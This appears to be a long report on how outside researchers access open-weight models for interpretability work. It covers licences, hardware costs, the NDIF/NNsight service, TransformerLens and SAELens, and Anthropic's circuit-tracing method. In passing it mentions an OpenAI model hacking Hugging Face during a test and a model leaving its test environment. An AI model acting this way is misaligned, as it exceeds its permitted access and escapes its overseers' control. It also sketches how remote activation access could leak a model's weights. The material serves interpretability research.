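| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closed | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Open | 30 billion | 1 |
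| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Open | 816 billion | 21 |

A typical academic's four GPUs can run Muse Glimmer but not the larger Muse Spark Open, which would need six H100s even if compressed to 4 bits per weight. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that two Apple desktop computers can run the larger model. They would be very slow, though, at producing the billions of activations an SAE needs.

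Running 42 billion active weights over 8 billion tokens takes about 6.7 × 10²⁰ operations, or roughly 370 H100-hours at half of peak speed, which would cost about $750 at $2 an hour. The real cost would be higher, because models that use only some of their weights at a time usually run less efficiently than this. But the main obstacle is that a group must have 21 chips at once, even if only for a day or so.

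### What the licences allow

Davison (2026) reports in *Meta launches open AI model* that Muse Glimmer has an Apache 2.0 licence. This open-source licence lets anyone modify the model and publish the result. Muse Spark Open has stricter terms. According to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, academic researchers can use it for free and train other models from it, but a business with more than $20 million in annual revenue must sign a separate agreement with Meta before offering the model to others as a service.

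This hardly affects a doctoral student who downloads the weights and trains an SAE, but it could affect anyone who hosts the model for others to examine remotely. Large universities take in far more than $20 million a year, and it is unclear from the reported terms whether a university offering such a service would count as a business. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, releases its models under permissive licences with no revenue limit.

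Meta's licence for Llama 4 did not grant rights to individuals or companies based in the European Union, which made the model awkward for many European groups to use in research, even though it was easy to download.

### The move to Qwen

While Meta hesitated, Chinese companies became major suppliers of open weights. Keenable's *Llama remains research's dominant open model* (2026) counts how many of 277,735 AI preprints mention each model family in the title or abstract. Llama peaked at 2.66% of papers in the last quarter of 2024 and fell to 1.92% by the summer of 2026. Qwen rose from 0.10% at the start of 2024 to 1.52% in the second quarter of 2026, and was at 1.30% in the incomplete third quarter. Gemma was at 0.88% and OLMo at 0.18%.

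Keenable generated this report automatically and did not check whether the papers used the models. A search for "Llama" can also pick up software with the word in its name. The direction is plausible, since downloads show something similar. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a paper under review, analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between 2020 and August 2025. American developers account for 27.5% of those downloads and Chinese developers for 6.3%. For models created in the final year, the American share is 15.8% and the Chinese share is 17.1%. The count includes image generators and hobby projects, so it is weak evidence about research.

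The same paper found that the share of downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. So researchers have more open-weight models to choose from, but usually cannot trace a behaviour to the training text that produced it.

SAEs are also available for Qwen. Qwen-Scope covers every layer of seven models, with two dictionaries or sparsity settings per layer, for a total of 544 SAEs. Two of the models are mixture-of-experts models, in which only some of the weights are active for each token, as in Muse Spark Open. Alibaba trained the SAEs only on the residual stream, using its own unpublished data. In one demonstration, a model answering in English drifted into Chinese. The team found that a feature for Chinese text was unusually strong, and suppressing it produced an answer entirely in English.

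*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fills some of the gaps with SAEs for Qwen3's chat models. They cover the attention and MLP outputs as well as the residual stream, and the training text is public. Researchers had earlier trained SAEs on public text for Llama, but with Qwen they had a company suite to improve on.

### How far open models lag

Open-weight models have come closer to the best closed ones. Reuters reported in *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek's V4-Flash rival the top American systems. Artzi (2026) was more cautious in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*. He saw what looked like a major step by the Chinese models in July, but called public benchmarks a very poor measure of capability and expected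 the size of the remaining gap to become clearer later.

Interpretability research lags further behind than these comparisons suggest, because most groups cannot examine the strongest open models. Llama Scope describes a 2024 model with 8 billion weights, and the largest model Qwen-Scope covers has 35 billion in total. A group that wants to know how a current frontier system plans a long task or decides to break a rule can download an open model that behaves somewhat similarly, but reading its activations takes far more chips than the group has. So a smaller gap between open and closed models helps only the groups that can run large open models.

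### The dispute over open weights

The American debate over open weights intensified in the summer of 2026, after an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face during a test and Chinese developers released stronger models. Hugging Face said it had used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself because closed models restrict cybersecurity work. Supporters of open weights could cite this as a case of an open model improving security, while opponents could object that Chinese companies were gaining influence.

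The US government has treated American and Chinese models differently. In August the Trump administration told developers that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, according to two Reuters sources. Zhou (2026) explains in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the administration had not banned Chinese open-weight models or put their makers on its trade blacklist over claims that they had copied American models. It was relying on narrower measures, such as procurement bans, and supporting American alternatives.

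Companies mostly take positions that suit their businesses. Zuckerberg argued that restrictions on training data put American developers at a disadvantage, and that blocking foreign open models would not work. He also defended distillation, training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic reported in October that others had tried to distil its Claude models on an industrial scale, and it limited users' editing of conversation history. That limit may also hinder outside researchers who study closed models by changing an earlier turn and observing the effect.

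Academics tend to favour open weights, and Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, admits that they have an interest too. He calls open models a lifeline for academic research, including his own. He attributes OpenAI's and Anthropic's opposition to their finances, and notes that Nvidia benefits when many companies train models and none is strong enough to design its own chips.

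His more difficult point is that volunteers can write open-source software in their spare time, but somebody has to pay for the chips and electricity that training needs. If open models learn from the outputs of closed ones, closed companies are partly paying for them. A group that relies on Qwen or DeepSeek may be relying on a subsidy that OpenAI, Anthropic or the Chinese state could withdraw. Even Olmo 3, a much smaller model, probably cost millions of dollars.

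The supply of open-weight models from China could also shrink for lack of chips. On 16 November the US Commerce Department announced a rule against Chinese companies using advanced American chips remotely through data centres in other countries. In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh cites an estimate that such access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026. An analyst quoted in Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* expects the rule to end most of that access. The effect on open weights may take months to appear. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship model on Huawei chips instead of American ones.

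### Who hosts the files

Most of the models and SAEs discussed here are on Hugging Face, including Llama Scope, Goodfire's SAEs and both Gemma Scope releases. In September The Next Web reported that Nvidia had confirmed it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and had promised to leave it open. Nvidia has a reason to keep the promise, because people who download models need chips to run them. But it also makes its own models and could favour them in search results, or charge for heavy use. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026), so someone else will decide how to keep the promise.

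Permissive licences make this dependence less serious. Anyone can copy an Apache-licensed model to another site, and Alibaba already publishes Qwen-Scope on ModelScope as well as on Hugging Face. Files that only one small group has uploaded, such as a doctoral student's SAEs for a single layer, are most at risk. Losing the host could erase that student's work, but it would only inconvenience Llama users, since thousands of people have copies of the model.

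### If new releases stopped

If Meta stopped releasing Llama models, an interpretability group would keep what it had already downloaded, because Meta cannot delete files from a university's disks. The 256 SAEs made for Llama 3.1 would work as well as before, and the group could still train new SAEs, patch activations, retrain the model and check other people's results. Researchers who have downloaded the SAEs can also carry on when a hosted service closes. Goodfire, which published *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, retired its demonstration site and API in February 2026, and anyone who had built a project on the hosted service had to change it.

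A pause in releases might even help some research. SAEs fit only the model they were trained on, or close relatives such as its chat version, so existing SAEs become less useful with each new model family. Llama Scope does not work on Muse Glimmer, and researchers would have to train about 200 more SAEs to give it the same coverage. They can study how a network copies a name or stores a fact without using this year's model, as the work on Pythia shows.

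If Meta stopped releasing new Llama models, research on new behaviour would suffer first. A 2024 model with 8 billion weights cannot work for hours as an agent, so its activations can't show why a more capable model left its test environment. Researchers could observe such behaviour only in closed models, whose activations they cannot patch. With each new generation, they would also find it harder to tell whether a mechanism found in Llama 3.1 survives in later designs, and companies would have more reason to dismiss outside findings as out of date.

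Unlike a halt in releases, a ban on Chinese models could force an American group to stop using a copy of Qwen it already had, especially if rules on government purchasing came to cover research grants. The group could go back to Llama, Gemma, Olmo or Muse Glimmer, but it would lose its SAEs for Qwen and could no longer repeat its own experiments.

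## NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric: shared computing for large models

Anyone can download the largest open-weight models, but few university groups have enough chips to run them. A team at Northeastern University in Boston has built two tools to help with this. NNsight is free software for writing experiments on a model's activations. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a publicly funded service that loads large models on its own chips and runs experiments researchers send in.

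### How far the research lagged behind the models

In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) first measured the problem their system was meant to solve. They took the 411 references of a 2024 survey of interpretability research and dropped papers published before 2019 and papers without experiments. They also dropped papers that studied only closed models, custom-built models or networks other than transformers, the standard architecture for language models. For each of the 184 remaining papers, they recorded the largest model studied and its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which guessing earns 25%.

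Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40%, although much stronger open-weight models were available. In 2019–2020 the median open-weight language model was 2.7 times as large as the median model studied in the papers, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

The sample consists of papers that one group of authors cited in an introduction to the field, so it is not random and probably favours well-known papers that set out a method on a small model. Some of the scores are guesses, because Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues gave each model without a published score the score of the model closest in size. Researchers may also choose a low-scoring model for reasons other than a lack of chips. Pythia, for example, falls below the 40% line, but a researcher might pick it for its 154 checkpoints.

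The sample is now two years old, but the NDIF team was still using it in 2026. *NDIF*, the team's abstract for a neuroscience conference, reports a 40% gap on MMLU between commonly studied models and frontier systems. A new count would need a harder test, since small models have improved and the strongest ones now answer most MMLU questions correctly. The 2026 papers that used Gemma Scope can't replace a new count, because the available SAEs limited their choice of model.

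### Why a 405-billion-weight model does not fit

Llama 3.1 405B was the largest model in Meta's 2024 release. In 16-bit format each weight takes two bytes, so the memory it needs is easy to work out:

405 billion × 2 bytes = 810 GB

The model's weights alone need 11 H100s, which hold 80 GB each. H100s usually come eight to a machine, so the model needs two machines, and the researcher's code must track which chip holds which slice of each activation. A typical academic's four GPUs hold 320 GB if they are all H100s. Compressing the weights to 4 bits each would shrink the model to about 203 GB, but rounding every weight changes the activations the researcher wants to study. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues put the practical limit for a well-equipped laboratory at about 70 billion weights.

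Separate copies also waste chips. If ten groups each loaded Llama 3.1 405B, they would fill 110 H100s with ten identical sets of weights. Most of those chips would sit idle while the researchers read their results, because an interpretability experiment may take less than a second. NDIF instead loads one copy for everyone to use.

### How an experiment reaches a shared model

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues illustrate NNsight with an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. They give the model the prompt "The truth is the" and set three neurons in one layer to 10 on the last token. This inverts the meaning of the model's output, for instance from "truth" to "lie".

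Researchers usually write such experiments in PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. They load the model, write a function that changes the activation, attach it to the right component, run the model and detach the function again. In NNsight, one line makes the change:

mlp.input[:, -1, neurons] = 10

The colon selects every prompt, −1 selects the last token, and "neurons" is the list of the three neurons. In the 2024 design, the experiment then went through these steps:

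1. NNsight downloaded a description of the model without its weights. The description lists every component and the shape of its activations, and it fits on any laptop.
2. The researcher wrote the change inside a marked block of code. NNsight recorded the operations in the block instead of carrying them out.
3. At the end of the block, NNsight had a complete plan: take the vector of neuron activations, replace three of its numbers, hand it back to the model and save the model's output.
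4. If the researcher had asked for remote execution, NNsight turned the plan into text and sent it to NDIF, which queued it for the right model.
5. NDIF ran the model on the prompt. When the computation reached the chosen layer, the server paused it, made the recorded change and continued with the new vector.
6. The server returned only the values that the researcher had asked to save.

The plan is called an intervention graph. It has two kinds of nodes, values and operations, and two kinds of links to the model. A getter carries a value out of the model into the researcher's operations, and a setter carries a result back. The intervention graph and the model's own computation together must not contain a loop. A researcher can read layer 5 and write the result into layer 10, but can't do the reverse in a single run, because layer 10 depends on layer 5. The reverse takes two runs, which the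 researcher can group into a session so that the saved value stays on the server in between.

When a model is spread over several chips, the server sends the whole graph to each of them. It gathers the slices of an activation into one vector, applies the change and splits the vector up again. The same line of code works whether the model fits on one chip or needs eleven. A student can test an experiment on a small model at home, then change the model's name and run it on NDIF.

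Users can safely share one copy of a model only if none of them can alter it for the others. The 2024 design added each researcher's operations to the model for a single run and let users access only copies of the weights. Garçon, an internal system Anthropic built in 2021, also let researchers experiment on remote models, but it ran whatever code they wrote, so each user needed a separate copy of the model. NDIF was designed to avoid that duplication.

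NNsight has since moved closer to Garçon's approach. In June 2025 NDIF prereleased version 0.5, which lets researchers run any code inside the marked block. According to its current documentation, NNsight extracts the code from the block and runs it in a separate thread alongside the model. Since version 0.5.16, from January 2026, it has sent the source code itself to the server. The new design is more convenient for researchers, who no longer have to work with stand-ins for values that don't exist yet. But a server that runs submitted code can't rely on the limits of a graph to keep users apart, so it needs other protections, such as isolating each user's process.

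### What the speed tests measured

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on 32 prompts from the naming task with John and Mary. They ran it on a university cluster, where the researcher must load the model first, and on NDIF, where the model is already loaded. The table gives the times in seconds.

| Model | Loading, cluster | Set-up, NDIF | Patching, cluster | Patching, NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
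| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| OPT 66B | 23.7 | 0.4 | 1.89 | 2.74 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.6 | 0.7 | 1.99 | 2.37 |

The NNsight paper concludes that remote execution improves running times for models with 3 billion weights or more, but this is true only if the time spent loading the model is included. In its detailed results, the patching step was slower on NDIF at every model size, usually by between a third of a second and nearly a second, because the request has to travel over the internet.

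How much time NDIF saves therefore depends on how many experiments a researcher runs in a row. For Llama 3.1 70B, NDIF saves 43.6 − 0.7 = 42.9 seconds at the start and loses 2.37 − 1.99 = 0.38 seconds on each run, so a cluster catches up after about 113 runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, it catches up after nine. A researcher who has the chips for an afternoon would do better to use them. But most researchers can't get the chips at all, which is the stronger argument for NDIF.

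The other comparison was with Petals, a system in which volunteers each hold a few layers of a large model and pass activations between their computers. The two were about equally fast at ordinary text generation, but NDIF was much faster at patching. Petals has to send activations to the researcher's own computer for the change and then take them back. For 32 prompts of 15 tokens on Llama 3.1 8B, one layer's activations come to:

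32 × 15 × 4,096 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 3.9 MB

On the test's 60 MB per second connection, the round trip takes about 0.13 seconds, so patching each of the 32 layers in turn would add about four seconds. NDIF can compute the result on the server and return one number for each prompt. The test ran both systems on a single GPU, without the delays of a real volunteer network, so Petals may be slower in practice than the test showed.

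Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues simulated up to 100 simultaneous users of Llama 3.1 8B and found that the median waiting time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users, because NDIF's server handled requests one at a time. They planned to combine several users' requests into one run of the model.

### The service in 2026

In June 2026, NDIF's home page, *Cracking open AI's black box*, listed one machine with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs and six machines with four older A40 GPUs each, a total of 32 GPUs for the national service. Google DeepMind alone was then using the equivalent of well over a million H100s.

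An H200 has 141 GB of memory, so the large machine has about 1,128 GB in total. That is enough for either Llama 3.1 405B or DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion weights and takes about 671 GB in the 8-bit format DeepSeek released. The machine cannot hold both at once, since together they need about 1,480 GB. The home page marks the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 as "hot" and Llama 3.1 405B and R1 as "warm", which presumably means that users must wait for the service to load the two larger models.

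In autumn 2025, NDIF began a pilot that let researchers request other models from Hugging Face. By April 2026, NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* was advertising models on demand, including checkpoints, which are useful for the kind of research that Pythia and Olmo make possible. Its examples included a 20-billion-weight model from OpenAI and an image generator. People who don't write code can use Workbench, a browser interface that NDIF opened to the public in October 2025.

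The service can respond quickly when a new kind of model appears. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. A month later, the labs of Martin Wattenberg and David Bau, NDIF's director, launched ARBOR, an open collaboration to study how such models work. NDIF hosted two smaller versions of R1, with 8 and 70 billion weights, for anyone who wanted to take part.

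It is harder to tell how many people use NDIF. The available figures all come from the project itself and measure different things. The home page lists more than 1,200 members of a Discord group and more than 110 published papers, while a separate NDIF page lists 32 papers. The larger count may include papers whose researchers ran NNsight on their own chips and never used the public service. Neither paper count shows how many papers studied a model too large for the researchers' own machines, which would be the best measure of whether NDIF has narrowed the gap it set out to close.

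Access to the service is free but, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, limited to researchers and students with an American affiliation or collaborator, though researchers anywhere can run NNsight on their own hardware. The Fudan group behind Llama Scope and the Milan group that tested shared SAEs could use the software, but they would need an American collaborator to use NDIF's chips. Users also need permission from a model's developer, which NNsight checks through Hugging Face. A restrictive licence from Meta would still apply to a researcher who never downloads the weights.

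### Public money and its end date

NSF announced a $9 million grant for NDIF in May 2024, arguing that researchers needed to see the internal computations of the largest models and that academia had no platform for this. The award runs from 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028, according to the federal record reproduced in HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*. By August 2025 NSF had committed $6.2 million of the grant, up from an initial $1.6 million.

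The $9 million is about three times what Ai2 spent on the final training run of its largest Olmo 3 reasoning model. NDIF can do a lot with this money because it does not have to train models and its chips belong to the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois, which has other NSF funding. *NSF Awards Additional $9.8 Million for Delta, DeltaAI*, published by NCSA, reports a further award for NCSA's two clusters. The original plan was to use DeltaAI, but NDIF's pages now name Delta. NDIF also draws on the National AI Research Resource, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, so its computing depends on several public budgets.

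A doctoral student who starts in the autumn of 2026 will probably still be in the program when the award ends. If NSF doesn't renew it, NNsight will still run on other hardware, and any university with a suitable cluster can set up its own copy of the server because the code is public. But the student would lose access to a machine that can hold the largest models. Users of Goodfire's hosted service had a similar problem when it closed, though the end date of a public award is known in advance.

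NDIF's staff would be harder to replace than its code. The project lists three software engineers and an outreach manager, along with the five professors who lead it. University research groups seldom have engineers whose main job is to maintain software for other people, and a graduate student who takes over a library usually also has a thesis to finish.

### TransformerLens and SAELens

Two other libraries that outside researchers rely on began as the work of individuals. Neel Nanda wrote one of them, TransformerLens, after leaving Anthropic, and credited Garçon, a private tool he had helped develop there, as an inspiration. Joseph Bloom worked on TransformerLens with him, and Bryce Meyer later took over its maintenance. Nanda went on to lead interpretability research at Google DeepMind.

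TransformerLens converts each model to a common layout with standard component names, so code written for GPT-2 needs few changes to run on Pythia or Llama. The conversion takes time. In tests by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, TransformerLens took 20.6 seconds to load Llama 3.1 8B, and NNsight took 6.0 seconds on the same cluster. Once the model was loaded, patching was equally fast with both tools.

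The larger burden is on TransformerLens's maintainers, who must write a new conversion whenever a developer changes the architecture. TransformerLens also works only with transformer language models, whereas NNsight works with any PyTorch network. NNsight keeps each model's own component names, so code often needs changes for every new model. NDIF has addressed this by publishing nnterp, a software layer that adds common names to NNsight.

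SAELens is a library for training, loading and analysing SAEs. Bloom started it and has maintained it with Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin. Google depends on these few developers to make Gemma Scope easy to use.

These libraries affect the balance between companies and outsiders because they determine what a student can try in a week. They cost very little compared with training a model. But an open-source library can outlast its original author only if someone else has time to maintain it, and neither TransformerLens nor SAELens has had an award like NDIF's.

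### What a shared service cannot do

NDIF suits short experiments. Researchers can train small additions to a model on it, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give code for a probe and for a small adapter that changes the output of one component. Training an SAE on the largest models is a different matter. Suppose a group wanted one for a single layer of Llama 3.1 405B, using 8 billion tokens, as Google DeepMind did for many of its SAEs:

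1. Running the model takes about 2 × 405 billion × 8 billion ≈ 6.5 × 10²¹ operations.
2. Eight H200s working at half their peak speed perform about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.
3. The run therefore takes about 1.6 million seconds, or nearly 19 days.

During those 19 days, nobody else could use the one machine that can hold the model. The group could not download the activations and train elsewhere instead, because the activations would fill about 260 terabytes and take 50 days to transfer at 60 MB per second. Outsiders who want SAEs for the largest open models still need a company, or a much larger public cluster, to train them.

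Newer models demand more of NDIF's hardware. In 16-bit format, Meta's Muse Spark Open needs about 1,630 GB of memory, more than NDIF's large machine has, though an 8-bit version would fit. The largest models on NDIF's home page in June 2026 dated from July 2024 and January 2025. NDIF has made the largest open models much more accessible to outside researchers, but the models it offers have fallen behind the newest releases.

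The service also has no access to closed models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could adopt the design without releasing their weights, since researchers would send experiments to the companies' servers and receive only the results. In principle, a university group could then patch activations in Claude or GPT.

But unrestricted access of this kind would leak the weights. Many components of a language model multiply a vector by a table of weights. In each MLP of Llama 3.1 8B, one such table takes in a vector of 4,096 numbers. Someone who recorded the inputs and outputs for 4,096 sufficiently different tokens, about as many as in a long article, could solve linear equations to recover the table almost exactly. Repeating this across the components would reconstruct much of the model.

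A company could prevent this by returning only summary results, such as the change in a model's preference for one answer over another. NNsight can already compute such results on the server. Researchers could still test whether a particular activation affects a behaviour, but they couldn't train their own SAEs without exporting large numbers of activations or doing the training on the company's chips. The company would also decide which summaries to allow and could refuse an experiment that might embarrass it.

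## Circuit tracing: a company's method rebuilt on open models

Anthropic does not let outside researchers read or change Claude's activations, but it has published much of the method its own researchers use to do so. The method, circuit tracing, maps the steps a model took to choose one token of its answer. Anthropic introduced it in March 2025 with experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku. By August, researchers at four other organisations had helped rebuild it for models anyone can download.

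### The work Anthropic built on

The method grew partly out of university research. SAEs show which features are active in a layer, but not how a feature in one layer produces a feature in the next, because each feature is spread over many neurons in the MLP between them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, dealt with this by replacing the MLP with a transcoder. Dunefsky was at Yale, Chlenski was at Columbia, and Nanda works at Google DeepMind.

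A transcoder feature always adds the same direction to the residual stream, in proportion to its strength. Its direct effect on a later feature is therefore a simple product:

effect of s on t = a_s × (d_s · e_t)

Here a_s is the strength of feature s on this prompt, d_s is the direction it adds, and e_t is the row of numbers feature t uses to read the stream. If d_s is (0.6, 0.8) and e_t is (1, 2), the term in brackets is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. A strength of 5 then gives an effect of 11. Only the strength depends on the prompt, so researchers can study the connection without choosing a prompt.

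Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders for models of 120 million to 1.4 billion weights and found them at least as sparse, accurate and easy to interpret as SAEs. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic acknowledge that the core logic of their graphs is "essentially the same" as Dunefsky's. They added transcoders that span layers, a way to account for errors, a new pruning method and an interactive display, and applied the expanded method to a much more capable model.

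### From a prompt to a graph

The clearest example comes from the companion paper by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It may have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it may have memorised a similar sentence. Its answer would be the same either way. To find out, the researchers did the following:

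1. They trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to imitate all of Haiku's MLPs, using about 16 billion tokens.
2. They ran the prompt and recorded the difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP output at each layer and token. They added these differences back as "error nodes". They also fixed the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, at their values in the real run. The corrected replacement then gives exactly Haiku's output on this prompt.
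3. They calculated how much each feature, token and error node contributed to each later feature and to the score for "Austin". These contributions are the edges of the attribution graph.
4. They pruned the graph, removing whatever had little influence on the answer.
5. They read the texts on which the remaining features were active, labelled the features and grouped similar ones by hand.
6. They changed the features in Haiku itself to test what the graph predicted.

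This example uses invented numbers to illustrate steps 3 and 4. Suppose a "Texas" feature has strength 6 and each unit adds 0.5 to the input of a "say Austin" feature. The edge between them has a weight of 6 × 0.5 = 3. If a "say a capital" feature and an error node contribute 1 each, "say Austin" receives 5 in total. "Say Austin" then adds 3 to the score for "Austin", and the "Dallas" features add 1 directly.

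To prune, the researchers turn each node's incoming edges into shares, ignoring minus signs. "Texas" supplies 60% of the input to "say Austin", which supplies 75% of the input to the answer, so the influence of "Texas" is 0.6 × 0.75 = 45%. The direct route from "Dallas" has 25%, and "say a capital" and the error node have 15% each. If a node reaches the answer by several routes, the researchers add them up. With all the shares in a table A, the influence of every node on every other is:

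B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

A² covers routes with two edges, A³ covers routes with three, and so on. I is the identity matrix, which leaves any table it multiplies unchanged. The default settings keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the answer. This typically leaves one node in ten and one edge in 500, but the result can still contain hundreds of nodes.

The tests on Haiku supported the two-step explanation. When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and Haiku output other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, Haiku output answers that were not capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, taken from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, Haiku output "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct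 path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so Haiku seems to have used both routes at once.

### How closely the graph matches the model

The error nodes make the replacement model match the original on the prompt being studied, but they make it harder to see how much the transcoder missed. Ameisen and colleagues measured this on a small 18-layer research model by running the replacement without error nodes. It predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Reconstruction error was about 11.5% for this model and 21.7% for Haiku, even though the Haiku transcoder used more features per token (235 versus 88).

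They also compared the influence that the graphs assigned to pairs of features with the effect of deleting the first feature in each pair. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graphs ranked every effect correctly. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change, but errors grew over later layers.

The intervention tests somewhat favor the graphs. The researchers usually changed a whole group of features, tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. Their method also guarantees that the effects on features within the layers they intervene on match the graph, so Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in the model's output, such as a switch to "Sacramento", as the most important evidence.

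The method's biggest gap is that it doesn't explain attention. If a passage mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", a language model will probably continue with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to it, which is that it also followed "Aunt". Earlier research on induction heads had already explained this, so Ameisen and colleagues admit that their method is in some ways a step backward here. Multiple-choice questions expose the same problem. In one graph, Haiku answers "B" because it has marked option B as correct, but the graph doesn't show how it determined that.

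### What Anthropic found in Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes and describe them as a biased sample.

Their most surprising result was evidence that Haiku sometimes plans its rhymes in advance. Haiku had to rhyme with a line ending in "grab it" and ended its own line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before Haiku wrote the second line. Suppressing them and adding a feature for "green" changed the ending, but only when the researchers did this at the line break. They found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, either the transcoder lacked the right features or Haiku had not planned.

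Ameisen and colleagues found that when Haiku adds 36 and 59, it calculates the last digit along one path and the approximate size of the sum along others. When they suppressed the features for numbers ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. But suppressing the features for numbers ending in 9 gave 91, when by the same reasoning it should have given 92. The paths are probably real, but the explanation does not account for every detail.

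The researchers also found features that represent being unable to answer, and found that features for familiar people and questions suppress them. A graph shows only active features, so the researchers had to compare prompts about a known person and an invented one to find this mechanism.

### An open library and a public website

In May 2025 Anthropic released circuit-tracer, an open-source library written by Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two participants in its fellowship programme, with Ameisen and Lindsey as mentors. According to PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, the library computes a graph, displays it in the same interface as the original papers, and lets users set features to any value and see how the output changes. Anthropic did not release the transcoder for Haiku, which would be of little use without Haiku's weights.

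The library first supported Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and later Qwen3 4B. For Gemma it used transcoders that Google DeepMind had already published. A student tracing a circuit in the summer of 2025 could therefore be applying Anthropic's method to Google's model, with Google's transcoders, through Neuronpedia, run by the small research organisation Decode.

Neuronpedia made the method available to people without chips or programming experience. Lin announced in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (2025) that users could generate graphs on the site, upload their own and share them. Two months later, Lin announced in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (2025) that users could also change features in the browser. By then users had generated more than 7,000 graphs, though nobody has reported how many led to published research.

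Training new cross-layer transcoders is much harder than using existing ones. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that one with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B needs about 210 H100-hours, or $420 at $2 an hour. One with 5 million features for the 9B model needs 3,844 hours, or about $7,700. But the money is less of an obstacle than the memory:

1. The 2B model has 26 layers, so 2 million features means about 77,000 per layer.
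2. As in Gemma Scope 2, a cross-layer transcoder for 26 layers needs 351 sets of directions, and here each direction has 2,304 numbers.
3. 351 × 77,000 × 2,304 ≈ 62 billion weights, or 124 GB in 16-bit format.
4. The usual training algorithm, Adam, keeps two further 32-bit numbers for each weight, which adds about 500 GB.

The total is around 620 GB, which would nearly fill eight H100s. A version of Adam that keeps only one extra number per parameter would reduce it to about 370 GB, but the four H100s a typical academic has hold only 320 GB. This is why most outsiders trace circuits with transcoders that someone else has trained.

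### The joint report of August 2025

*The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (2025), by Lindsey, Ameisen and other researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, reported on the first replications. By then EleutherAI had written a separate library, Attribute, and Goodfire had its own internal version. Much of the testing therefore took place outside Anthropic, though its researchers helped write up the results.

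The Dallas example worked on Gemma 2 2B, a much weaker model than Haiku. Features for Texas activated before features for saying "Austin", and there was also a shortcut. In Llama 3.2 1B, Hanna and a colleague found features that mark where a clause ends. The model uses them on fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file", where the file may be what the suspect changed or the subject of the next clause. Changing these features changed how Llama continued the sentence.

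Goodfire tested the method on a problem that earlier researchers had studied without transcoders. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 has to continue with a number above 11. Goodfire found features that help with this, including one that is active only when the starting year ends in a number near 11 and promotes larger numbers. Others promote larger numbers whatever the starting year. But the overall findings differed from the earlier ones, and one feature promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. Goodfire saw the result as support for the method, but also as a possible sign that the method may represent a mechanism differently from the model.

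Addition provides stronger evidence of such a difference. Other researchers have found signs that language models place numbers along a helix and add them by rotation, like moving the hand of a clock to add hours. Attribution graphs of the same task show separate features for combinations of digits, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues conclude that transcoders can "shatter" a geometric structure because they are trained to reproduce outputs, not to preserve shapes. A transcoder could therefore get every sum right and still misdescribe how the model handles numbers. Since this can happen in open models, the account of addition in Haiku could have the same fault.

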